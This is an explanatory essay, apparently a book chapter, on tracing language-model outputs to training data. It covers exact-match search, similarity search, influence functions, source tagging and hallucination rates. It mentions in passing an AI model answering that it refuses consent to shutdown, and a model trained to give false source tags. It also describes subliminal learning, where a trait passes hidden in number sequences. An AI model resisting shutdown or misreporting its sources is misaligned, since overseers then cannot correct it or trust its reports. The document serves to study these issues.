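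The filter for rare matches should have removed a stock phrase like this, but its formula treats each word as independent of the others. Suppose each of the phrase's eight words makes up one in a hundred words of the training data, which overstates how common "entrepreneur" is. The formula then gives the phrase a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. A two-word name in which each word is one in a million gets 10⁻¹², so the filter would rank the stock phrase as rarer than the name. Counting pairs or triples of words would reduce this problem, but Liu and colleagues decided against it because storing the counts in advance was too difficult.

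The clinic's 30-day convention could produce a more convincing false match. Thousands of training documents probably contain a phrase such as "within 30 days of discharge". If 5,000 do, each has a 1 in 500 chance of appearing, because OLMoTrace picks ten at random. BM25 then ranks those ten by their similarity to the rest of the answer. The administrator would see a respectable, on-topic page about hospital readmissions and naturally take it for the source, even though removing that page from training would almost certainly not have changed the answer.

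Even when a phrase is distinctive, the matching text may not be its original source. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo Baggins shouts that line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan had probably borrowed it.

Matches in ordinary use also tend to be short. When Barmina and colleagues gave three open models everyday sentences to continue, the longest match in each output averaged between 13 and 18 tokens, depending on the model and the data. When they prompted with the opening of a training document, a common way to get a model to reproduce training text, the average rose to between 25 and 32. Some outputs from everyday prompts matched the training data in full, but most of these were trivial, such as "Thank you!"

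Several rare phrases together are better evidence than one common phrase. Ai2 describes a study that searched self-published novels for expressions that appear in a few published books but nowhere in the web text covered by infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace. Top-selling novels in which a detector had flagged a lot of text as AI-written contained more of these expressions. Ai2 acknowledges that a match doesn't show where a phrase originated or who wrote it. The pattern suggests that the text draws on books, but it doesn't identify a particular book or author to credit.

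### Small changes that hide a copy

Exact matching also misses copies that a person would consider identical. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which uses the same search engine to count copies of sentences, points out that a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place is enough to hide a copy, so its counts are minimums.

Programmers often rename things in copied code, and models do the same to fit a user's project. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) imitated this by replacing some of the recurring names in code fragments with random strings. They then used OLMoTrace to search for the original among 100,000 snippets. They scored each search 1 if the right snippet came first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, then averaged the scores. For fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace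 scored 44.3%. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other programs also contained, so the original often no longer ranked first.

The researchers' tool scored 89.6%. It first searches by meaning for 100 candidates, then compares overlapping pieces of code, which need not be adjacent. The comparison seems to favour their tool, because it was tested on a mixture of altered and unaltered fragments, while OLMoTrace was tested only on altered ones. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since replacing three times as many names lowered their tool's score by only about three points. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name.

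People can also read too much into a lack of long matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo 2's training data for text from the model's answers to moral questions. It found little word-for-word overlap, most of it in the reasoning around a judgement rather than in the judgement itself. The paper presents this as evidence that the model wasn't reproducing memorised moral decisions. The result is evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could still pick up an opinion from thousands of web pages and express it in words that none of them used.

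### Matching by meaning

Searching by meaning should work better when the wording has changed. An encoder, another kind of language model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar vectors. The search then looks for the training passages whose vectors are closest to the output's.

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, uses this approach. Guide Labs released it in February 2026, calling it the first interpretable model that could trace any token it generates to its prompt, to concepts that people can understand, and to its training data. According to the announcement, the training trace showed "where in the training data the model's knowledge originates".

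The technical report that followed in August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), claims much less. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues write that they do not estimate the effect of removing a training example, because the usual calculation is impractical for a model of this size. They call their method "approximate semantic-similarity retrieval" and "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". The feature the company had announced as tracing text to its training data is therefore a search for similar passages.

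It works in four stages:

1. Guide Labs divided the training text into about 11 billion chunks, typically a few sentences each, and an encoder turned every chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. To make the index manageable, the company compressed each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64. The finished index takes up 808 gigabytes, whereas the uncompressed vectors would need about 45 terabytes.
3. When Steerling writes a passage, the system averages the model's internal values across its tokens. A small additional network converts the average into the encoder's format, because Steerling and the encoder represent text differently.
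4. The system returns the training chunks with the closest vectors, along with links to their sources.

Madsen and colleagues tested the index by searching for 1,000 chunks that were already in it. The right chunk was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time, which shows that compression did little damage. But the test was easy because every query had an exact counterpart in the index, and it skipped the third stage, in which the system converts Steerling's internal values. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the search finds a passage that Steerling has paraphrased, let alone one that influenced it.

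Searching by meaning also produces false matches. A search for "Most readmissions were for infection" would probably return medical articles about infection and readmission. They would look like good sources, but none could explain why six patients returned to this particular clinic. The "anti-documents" in *DataDignity*, which have the right topic but the wrong facts, exploit the same weakness.

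Outside criticism of Steerling has mostly concerned its concepts. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, argued that since Guide Labs had trained the model to match its internal activity to labelled concepts, the model might look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs has a partial answer, because the concepts feed directly into the scores that determine each token, and the company reports that they account for over 84% of the total contribution. However, that figure includes roughly 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels assigned in advance. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that training can make a labelled concept carry information its label doesn't describe, and they adjusted the training to limit this.

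The objection applies more strongly to the training trace than to the concepts. Changing a concept changes what Steerling writes, but deleting a passage from the index would leave the model's output exactly the same.

### Borrowed ideas in new words

A model can also copy an idea while changing nearly all the words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to look for this in 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them as new proposals, and the other 14 were examples of AI's abilities showcased in earlier studies. The experts scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and 4 if much of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit.

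Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores to reflect their replies. Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24%, had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. The share was 36% when they included cases where they couldn't reach the authors.

The proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" described a way to measure how unsure a language model is of its answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper step by step, but it called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The paper's authors confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had assessed the proposal for novelty and missed the match, probably because nobody had asked them to look for a source.

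Automated checks did badly. The system that wrote the new proposals used a model to search an academic database and compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers. This check removed only about 1% of proposals, and the documents that later scored 5 had all passed this kind of check. Gupta and Pruthi also tested two other tools on the 12 confirmed cases. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, didn't find the source of any of them. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning as well as by keyword, found the source of one.

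To learn why such checks fail, the researchers had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. A model given both the proposal and the original paper recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When it had to search for the original, it succeeded 51% or 69% of the time, depending on the model, so finding the right paper was harder than recognising the copying. Searching by meaning didn't solve the problem in this study, though newer models may well search better.

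The 24% figure has its own weaknesses. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume that the documents were plagiarised, which may have made them too ready to see a match. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. The experts also didn't examine any proposals written by people, so the study can't show that models borrow more often than researchers do.

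A match also doesn't show how the ideas got into the new proposals. The system that wrote them began by searching for related papers and giving them to the model, so a source may have been in the prompt. The model may instead have learned the idea in training, or arrived at it independently. Scholars who credit whoever published an idea first would cite the 2023 paper in any of these cases. But an author who wanted payment for the use of a paper in training would need to show that the model had learned from it, and even a step-by-step match doesn't prove that.

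## Estimating which training documents shaped the output

An author who wants payment for the use of a paper in training needs evidence of the paper's influence on the output. Influence here means how much the output would change if developers retrained the model without the paper. Nobody will retrain a large model for each document, so researchers estimate this change from the existing model, mostly with a formula from 1970s statistics. A model small enough to retrain by hand shows how the formula works.

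### Removing one number from an average

Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. The model has a single weight, θ, and predicts that value every time. The loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², and training chooses the θ with the lowest average loss, which is the mean, 5. Without the 8, the mean would be 4, so the true effect of removing the 8 is to change θ by −1.

The influence function estimates this effect without retraining. It needs the gradient of the removed number, which is how fast the loss on that number changes as θ increases. For the 8, this is θ − z = 5 − 8 = −3. The gradients of the four numbers are 3, 1, −1 and −3. They add up to zero, which is why training settles at 5. The formula also needs the Hessian, H, which measures how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. With a sharp curve, even a small move away from 5 would raise the loss on the other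 numbers a lot, so losing one number cannot shift θ far. Here H is 1, and for N training examples the estimate is:

change in θ ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the removed example = ¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75

The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because it uses the curvature of all four numbers even though one has been removed. The other three contribute a curvature of only ¾, and −0.75 ÷ ¾ gives the true answer, −1. In this model the estimate always falls short by one part in N, so with a million numbers the error would hardly matter.

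An investigator usually cares about a particular output, called the query, rather than about the weights. Another gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on the query:

change in query loss ≈ (1/N) × query gradient × H⁻¹ × document gradient

If the query is the number 7, its gradient is 5 − 7 = −2, and the formula predicts that removing the 8 will raise the loss on the 7 by ¼ × (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 1.5. The true rise is 2.5. A positive result means the document made the output more probable.

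A language model's gradient has one entry for every weight. Apart from the correction for curvature, a document scores highly if training on it would push the weights in the same direction as training on the output. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. No computer can store a table that large, let alone invert it, so the methods in use differ mainly in how they approximate it.

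### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Both assumptions hold for the average, but not for a large network. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The formula divides by zero in directions where the loss is flat, and the estimate's sign can be reversed if the loss curves downwards in others.

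Researchers get around this by using a version of the curvature that is never negative and adding a small positive constant to it. The formula then always gives a result, but it estimates a slightly different quantity. As Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, it now estimates how the finished model would respond to a little more or less emphasis on a document if the model's weights and other predictions stayed close to their current values. They expect it to miss larger changes, such as a network reorganising itself partway through training.

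Retraining isn't a perfect standard either. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measured effect of leaving out one example is very sensitive to the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data produce different models, and the difference between them can easily hide the effect of a single document.

Some methods follow the training run step by step instead of assuming a lowest point. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with the true effect of leaving a document out of one training step. The existing formulas assumed a simpler way of updating the weights than AdamW, which most developers use. At the highest learning rate they tried for each model, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for the small model GPT-2, and from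 0.16 to 0.28 for a Llama model with a billion weights.

The remaining error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and with the number of training steps remaining after a document was used. The estimates are therefore probably least reliable for documents used early in a long training run.

### The first estimates for large models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous record of 300 million. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent.

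One study looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. In the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Larger models seem to draw on passages related in theme, which a search for matching words would miss.

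Influence was usually spread over many passages. It was also surprisingly sensitive to word order: a passage had significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. For example, if a prompt about readmissions leads the model to write "within 30 days", a training sentence that mentions the 30 days before readmissions would be credited with almost no influence.

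The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed passages with even more influence. They also left out fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a method that was able to search all 365 million passages of the training data for a model with 8 billion weights. TrackStar compresses the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers and scales all gradients to the same length, so that long passages don't dominate. The index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

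The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as where someone died. They checked whether the passages it found stated the fact, and whether training the model on those passages for one more step made it more likely to give the right answer. BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. It scored 0.69 to TrackStar's 0.34, where 1 means that such a passage always came first. But TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's.

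Many of the influential passages contained only a hint of the fact. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may simply have learned that people with this name are often Ethiopian. Other results were noise, such as a podcast listing retrieved for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

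The second test favours TrackStar because a training step follows the gradient, and TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients. Berdoz and colleagues found no such advantage in a similar test on a small model trained on Wikipedia. A training step on BM25's top passage changed the probability of a generated sentence by 159% on average, compared with 4% for TrackStar's top passage and 1.6% for a random one. However, their test left out one of TrackStar's corrections and counted both increases and decreases in probability.

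Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared facts with reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. For reasoning, as the title indicates, Ruis and colleagues emphasise texts that show how to do something. If they are right, worked examples of percentages influenced the clinic's 15% more than any text about hospitals did.

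### Checking by retraining

None of these early studies retrained a large model to check the estimates. Sindlinger and colleagues later ran this check on small models similar to GPT-2. They trained the models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that had a chosen property. The property was either a grammatical pattern, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself", or a fact. If only the model trained on all the data passed a test, it had probably learned the answer from the removed sentences, and a good method should rank those sentences among the most influential.

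In the largest of these models, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property for one grammatical pattern, but only 30% did for reflexives. For facts, the best figures were 35% and 26%, depending on the training data. The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence than a nearly identical incorrect one, and an investigator wouldn't normally have such a pair. For two of the four patterns, the correct sentence alone was not enough.

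Most of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names involved. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical result would mention Paris but not France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned just one name, and only 19% mentioned both.

Models often still learned a fact after its obvious sources were removed from the training data. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which its data offered reasonable evidence. For each one, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both names, and for less common names every sentence that mentioned either. The retrained model lost only 261 of these facts. It may have guessed some of the rest, because it only had to rank the right answer above a few dozen others. Still, an author whose article states a fact can't assume that the model needed that article,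 or any similar one, to learn it.

A highly ranked sentence that lacks the property may also have influenced the output. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked the training sentences of five small models for 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained the models. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This held for every pattern in every model, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points.

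One of these sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It lacks the complicated clause that defines the pattern, but it shows "themselves" agreeing with a plural subject. A person looking for the model's sources would probably have passed over it.

This is good evidence that influence scores contain information about training. But it concerns 60,000 sentences at a time, and Dai and colleagues warn that a sentence's score does not directly predict the effect of retraining without it. An engineer can still use the scores to choose which data to remove, but they can't support an author's claim that one paper made a difference.

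Berdoz and colleagues estimated influence in reverse, then also checked their estimates by retraining. They briefly trained a finished model on its own output, once to make the output more likely and once to make it less likely, and looked for the training texts whose loss changed most. Retraining without the top 20, 50 or 100 texts made the output less likely than retraining without the texts chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a search by meaning. They checked only four outputs from one small model.

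### Fifty documents that teach the same fact

With real data, nobody knows for certain which documents taught a model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts that a model could not have learned from anything else in its training. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sending objects to different queues. They then varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured what share of the right documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

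On the made-up functions, the recall of a method called TRAK fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. TRAK's recall also dropped to nearly zero when the researchers added documents that copied the wording of the test questions but described irrelevant functions. BM25 did well throughout, mainly because the made-up names appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

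Each of 50 documents that teach the same fact has very little influence by the removal test. The methods still should have succeeded, because they only had to rank these documents above others that didn't teach the fact. Yu and colleagues found two reasons why the methods failed.

One is dilution. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, but the usual score averages over all of them.

The other reason is the training loss, which is normally −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − p, so when the model gives the correct token a 99% probability, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without that factor. As a result, the signal from documents that state a fact weakens as the model learns the fact better. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(p / (1 − p)), which removes the 1 − p factor,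 and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

In one test, recall was 0.01 with the standard method, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with only the new loss, and 1.00 with both changes. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The new loss also helped in a retraining test on another dataset. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model reduced its accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with the old one. Selecting tokens made little difference in this test. All the answers in the main experiment were a single token long. The best number of tokens to keep varied between tasks, and an investigator who doesn't already know the right documents has no obvious way to choose it.

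The clinic's 30-day convention would be much harder to trace, because the documents that contain it share their wording with many irrelevant ones and the model learned it long before fine-tuning.

### Whether the methods agree

If several methods picked the same documents, an investigator could be more confident in the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods came from four families, which used gradients, the model's internal values, the meaning of the text, or shared words.

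The researchers checked how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, accuracy exceeded 65% only between word-based and meaning-based methods. Agreement about the ranking of all 1,000 documents was weaker still, and it was negligible between gradient-based and meaning-based methods.

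Some of this disagreement is expected, because a keyword search measures resemblance and need not match an estimate of influence. But a company could truthfully report that a respectable method found no link between its model and a book, while the book's author truthfully reported that another method found one. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method suits their claim.

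A court could ask both sides to name their method before seeing any results, and to test it by retraining a smaller model. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affect small and large models in similar ways, so such a test would have some value. The results might not hold for the larger model, though, because in the study with the bishops and Hal examples, the two sizes of model drew on very different passages.

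### Teaching the model to name its source

A developer can also plan for tracing before training begins. *DebugLM* assigns a tag to each dataset and trains the model on every example twice, once normally and once with a special token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later puts that token before a question, the model adds a tag to its answer.

In tests on five datasets with two 8-billion-weight models, the tag was right about 96% of the time. It was also right for most answers when the researchers gave each of 199 fictional authors a separate tag. Producing a tag takes almost no extra computation, whereas TrackStar needs a gradient for every training passage.

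But a separate model with only a billion weights did slightly better, at about 98%, when the researchers trained it to sort answers by dataset. It had no access to how the first model produced an answer, so it could only match the answer to the dataset it resembled. The tag may also reflect only this resemblance.

The researchers' best evidence against this is a test in which the model answered with a single letter. Its tags remained accurate, while methods that compared the answer with the training data mostly failed. However, the model still had the question as input, which may have been enough to identify the topic. A stronger test would remove a dataset, retrain the model, and check whether the answers previously tagged with that dataset changed.

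Developers can't add tags to a model they have already trained, and nobody knows whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. Someone could also deliberately train a model to give false tags. Because every training example had a tag, the model would probably attach one to an invented statement too. If it made up the infections at the clinic, it might name a medical dataset that contains nothing about that clinic.

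### A trait hidden in numbers

All these methods are easier to trust if a person can read the documents they find and see the connection to the output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where this is impossible, which they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment, they told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model on the results. The data never mentioned cats, but the second model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

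Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model. Other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. Researchers still disagree about how general it is. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

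A search for similar text would not find the number sequences, because they don't resemble the answer about cats in wording or meaning. An influence estimate doesn't depend on that resemblance, so it might still rank them highly. But an investigator who saw them at the top of the list would have good reason to dismiss them as noise, like the podcast listing for Cadillac. The investigator could find out that they mattered by retraining the model without them, or by learning from the developer that a model instructed to love cats had written them.

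## What it means when no source is found

The number sequences behind the answer about cats were a real source, but nobody would recognise them as one. More often, a tracing tool returns no source at all. Concluding from this that the model made the sentence up can be wrong more often than right, even when the tool is quite good.

### Four reasons for a missing trace

Suppose the administrator uses a tool that compares each sentence of the answer with the clinic's annual report. The tool finds no source for either "Most readmissions were for infection" or "Readmissions are usually counted within 30 days." The model invented the first statement but learned the second in training.

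A missing trace has at least four possible explanations:

1. The model invented the statement.
2. The model inferred it, as with the 15% figure.
3. The model learned it from data that the tool cannot search, as with the 30-day convention.
4. The source is there, but the tool missed it. If the annual report had included a scanned chart of the reasons for readmission, the infection claim might have come from the chart. Gurioli and colleagues showed that even a tool with the right source in its index can lose it when someone renames a few variables.

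What the editor of the board's papers does next depends on which explanation is right. For example, the editor does not need to ask the clinic about infections if the answer is in a chart that the tool overlooked.

Sorting by hand doesn't always separate these cases either. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for evaluating citations, sorts the sentences of an answer by whether they come from the user's question, the retrieved text, earlier sentences of the answer, or the model itself. The last group includes both the model's general knowledge and "unsupported facts", so both clinic sentences belong in it.

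Researchers also disagree about whether the 30-day sentence is a hallucination. Many use the term for any statement that the retrieved documents don't support. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that such a statement may be correct, and would reserve the term for false ones. By their definition, the sentence would not be a hallucination if it turned out to be true. It would still be invented, because the model had no basis for it.

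### The odds that an untraced sentence is invented

Suppose a model invents 5 of every 100 sentences. The tool finds a source for 90% of the other 95, which leaves 9.5 untraced. It wrongly assigns a source to 20% of the invented sentences, which leaves 4 untraced. About 30% of the 13.5 untraced sentences are therefore invented.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the search, the odds that a sentence is invented are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A missing trace is eight times as common among invented sentences as among the others (80% against 10%), so the odds become 8 to 19, and 8/27 is 30%. Changing one figure at a time gives:

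| Sentences that are invented | Other sentences with a source found | Invented sentences wrongly given a source | Untraced sentences that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 7% |
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 99% | 20% | 81% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 90% | 0% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 17% |

The result depends heavily on how often the model invents things and how often the tool misses real sources. Eliminating wrong assignments only raises the result from 30% to 34%.

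Wrong assignments do more harm among sentences that have a trace, because readers are less likely to check those. They are also easy to make. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an automated check may match two sentences on the same topic with different dates. Abbas and colleagues ran into this problem in their fact-swapping test, where any claim from memory disagreed with the altered passages. A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another should have given these claims low support scores, but on average it scored them higher (0.329) than claims the language model had taken from the passages (0.214).

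While building a dataset, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o search the web and label claims as true, false or unverifiable. When they checked the labels, about 90% of the "true" ones were right, but only about 40% of the "false" and "unverifiable" ones were. A search that failed to confirm a claim was therefore not good evidence that the claim was false or unverifiable.

### Why models invent, and what they invent

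A single rate of invented facts, such as 5%, hides large differences between kinds of fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a large open model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* begins its explanation with the first stage of training, before any fine-tuning. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. The paper compares the problem to working out a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no algorithm could do however many photographs it had.

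The mathematical argument is that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a judge: if it gives a statement more than a certain probability, count the statement as valid, and otherwise as an error. Now test this judge on an equal mixture of true statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

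A question about one person's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. If the birthday never appeared in training, the judge can do no better than chance, an error rate of ½. The model's error rate in writing is then at least 2 × ½ − 0.005 − δ, which is over 99% when δ is zero.

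The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but this stage of training rewards it for matching the text. If people in the text nearly always give a date, a model that kept declining would match badly and δ would be large. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes how the accurate probabilities developers normally want can, for rare facts, force a model to give some probability to statements it has never seen, including false ones.

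Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them were each the only one of its species, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this minimum for sampling error, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the minimum falls from 20% to about 8%, but with a billion it barely changes.

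Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but noted an exception. Article titles seldom appear only once in training text, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. Naser's test of ten commercial models showed that models invent them anyway, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

Grading probably also encourages models to guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it. They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only when *p* − 9(1 − *p*) is above zero, or when *p* is above 90%.

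A program can avoid invention entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to all others, though few people would want to use it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in Nature, says that errors from the first stage are unavoidable for one-off details but not for regularities such as grammar.

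The reason six patients went back to one small clinic is clearly a one-off detail, so an editor should suspect the infection sentence before running any tool. If models invent 30% of statements like it, finding no trace with the tool from the first calculation raises the probability that this one is invented to 77%.

For the 30-day sentence, a missing trace is almost no evidence of whether the sentence is true or invented. The annual report contains no general knowledge about readmission, so a tool that searches only the report will usually return nothing for a sentence of this kind, and is equally likely to do so in either case.

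### False statements that have a source

Kalai and colleagues' theorems assume training text without errors. Real training text is full of them, so some false statements have sources. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, went looking for these. They gave 14 models, all old by now, a set of 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, checked the answers automatically, and searched training text for some of the errors. They sorted these into three types:

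- **Type A:** the training data contained the correct fact.
- **Type B:** the training data contained the wrong fact, or a fact that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** the training data contained neither.

An error can be both A and B, since the web contains accurate articles about where Barack Obama was born and also conspiracy theories.

The mixture varied a great deal between tasks. When models wrote programs, they sometimes tried to import software packages that don't exist, such as "your_module" in the case of Llama 3. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of these package names appeared in the text that the researchers searched. Often the name was correct there because it referred to, for example, a file in a programmer's own project or a package that had since been withdrawn.

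When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the training text. Other prompts were about supposedly famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Some models described these meetings, but the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the stories probably had no source.

A tool that searches the training data will often find a document that contains the false statement for a Type B error, or one on the same subject that contradicts it for a Type A error. Only Type C errors should turn up no trace, so looking for missing traces would catch only some false statements, even with a perfect index.

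These results are less solid for most of the models than for OLMo, the only traced model whose developers had published its training data. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that the developers may have used or that resemble what they used, so "neither" may mean that the fact was in a collection the researchers could not search. They also searched for facts as the models had stated them, so they could miss a fact that a document only implied.

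Ravichander and colleagues also read 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models. In 83, the model had garbled something in the text it was summarizing, and in the other 17 it had added a fact from outside, as in the infection sentence. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes that kind of addition, a plausible cause attached to a real event, and notes that every name in the sentence may still be correct. A tool that relies on resemblance would probably find a matching passage for most of the 83 garbled statements. In summaries, then, such a tool may wrongly assign a source to far more than the assumed 20% of invented sentences.

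### Measuring the rates

Replacing these assumptions with measurements requires test data that includes invented sentences. The TROVE dataset of Zhu and colleagues has none, so researchers can use it to measure how often a tool misses a source, but not how often a tool names a source for an invented sentence.

Other datasets do include them, and *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses three. In RAGTruth, people marked the unsupported stretches of answers and summaries. TofuEval includes meeting summaries, and RAGBench provides short answers to questions. In the meeting summaries, 446 of 2,415 sentences (18%) were unsupported. If we use this rate instead of 5%, the share of untraced sentences that are invented rises from 30% to about 64%.

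That is probably an overestimate, because "unsupported" in these datasets means unsupported by the context, even if the statement is true general knowledge. The two clinic sentences would have the same label.

Fadeeva and colleagues' dataset records separately whether the retrieved text supports a claim and whether the claim is true, so it can distinguish true unsupported claims from false ones. It covers answers by four small models to 76 questions. But the researchers removed every claim they could not verify, which would have included the reasons for readmission at a small clinic. The dataset therefore leaves out the invented claims that matter most to the hospital board, which are the ones outsiders can't check.

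Their own method for flagging false claims splits the probability in two:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

For both clinic sentences the first product is close to zero, so the result depends almost entirely on the last factor. In long answers, that factor is estimated by removing the retrieved documents and measuring the probability the model then assigns to the claim. This should work well for the 30-day convention but may work badly for the infection claim. Infection is a common reason for readmission, so the model may assign the sentence a high probability with or without the report, which is presumably why it wrote the sentence.

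### Was a document in the training data?

A tool like OLMoTrace can look for the 30-day convention only in published training data. When the data are secret, an outsider can still pick a likely document and try to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training set, which researchers call membership inference.

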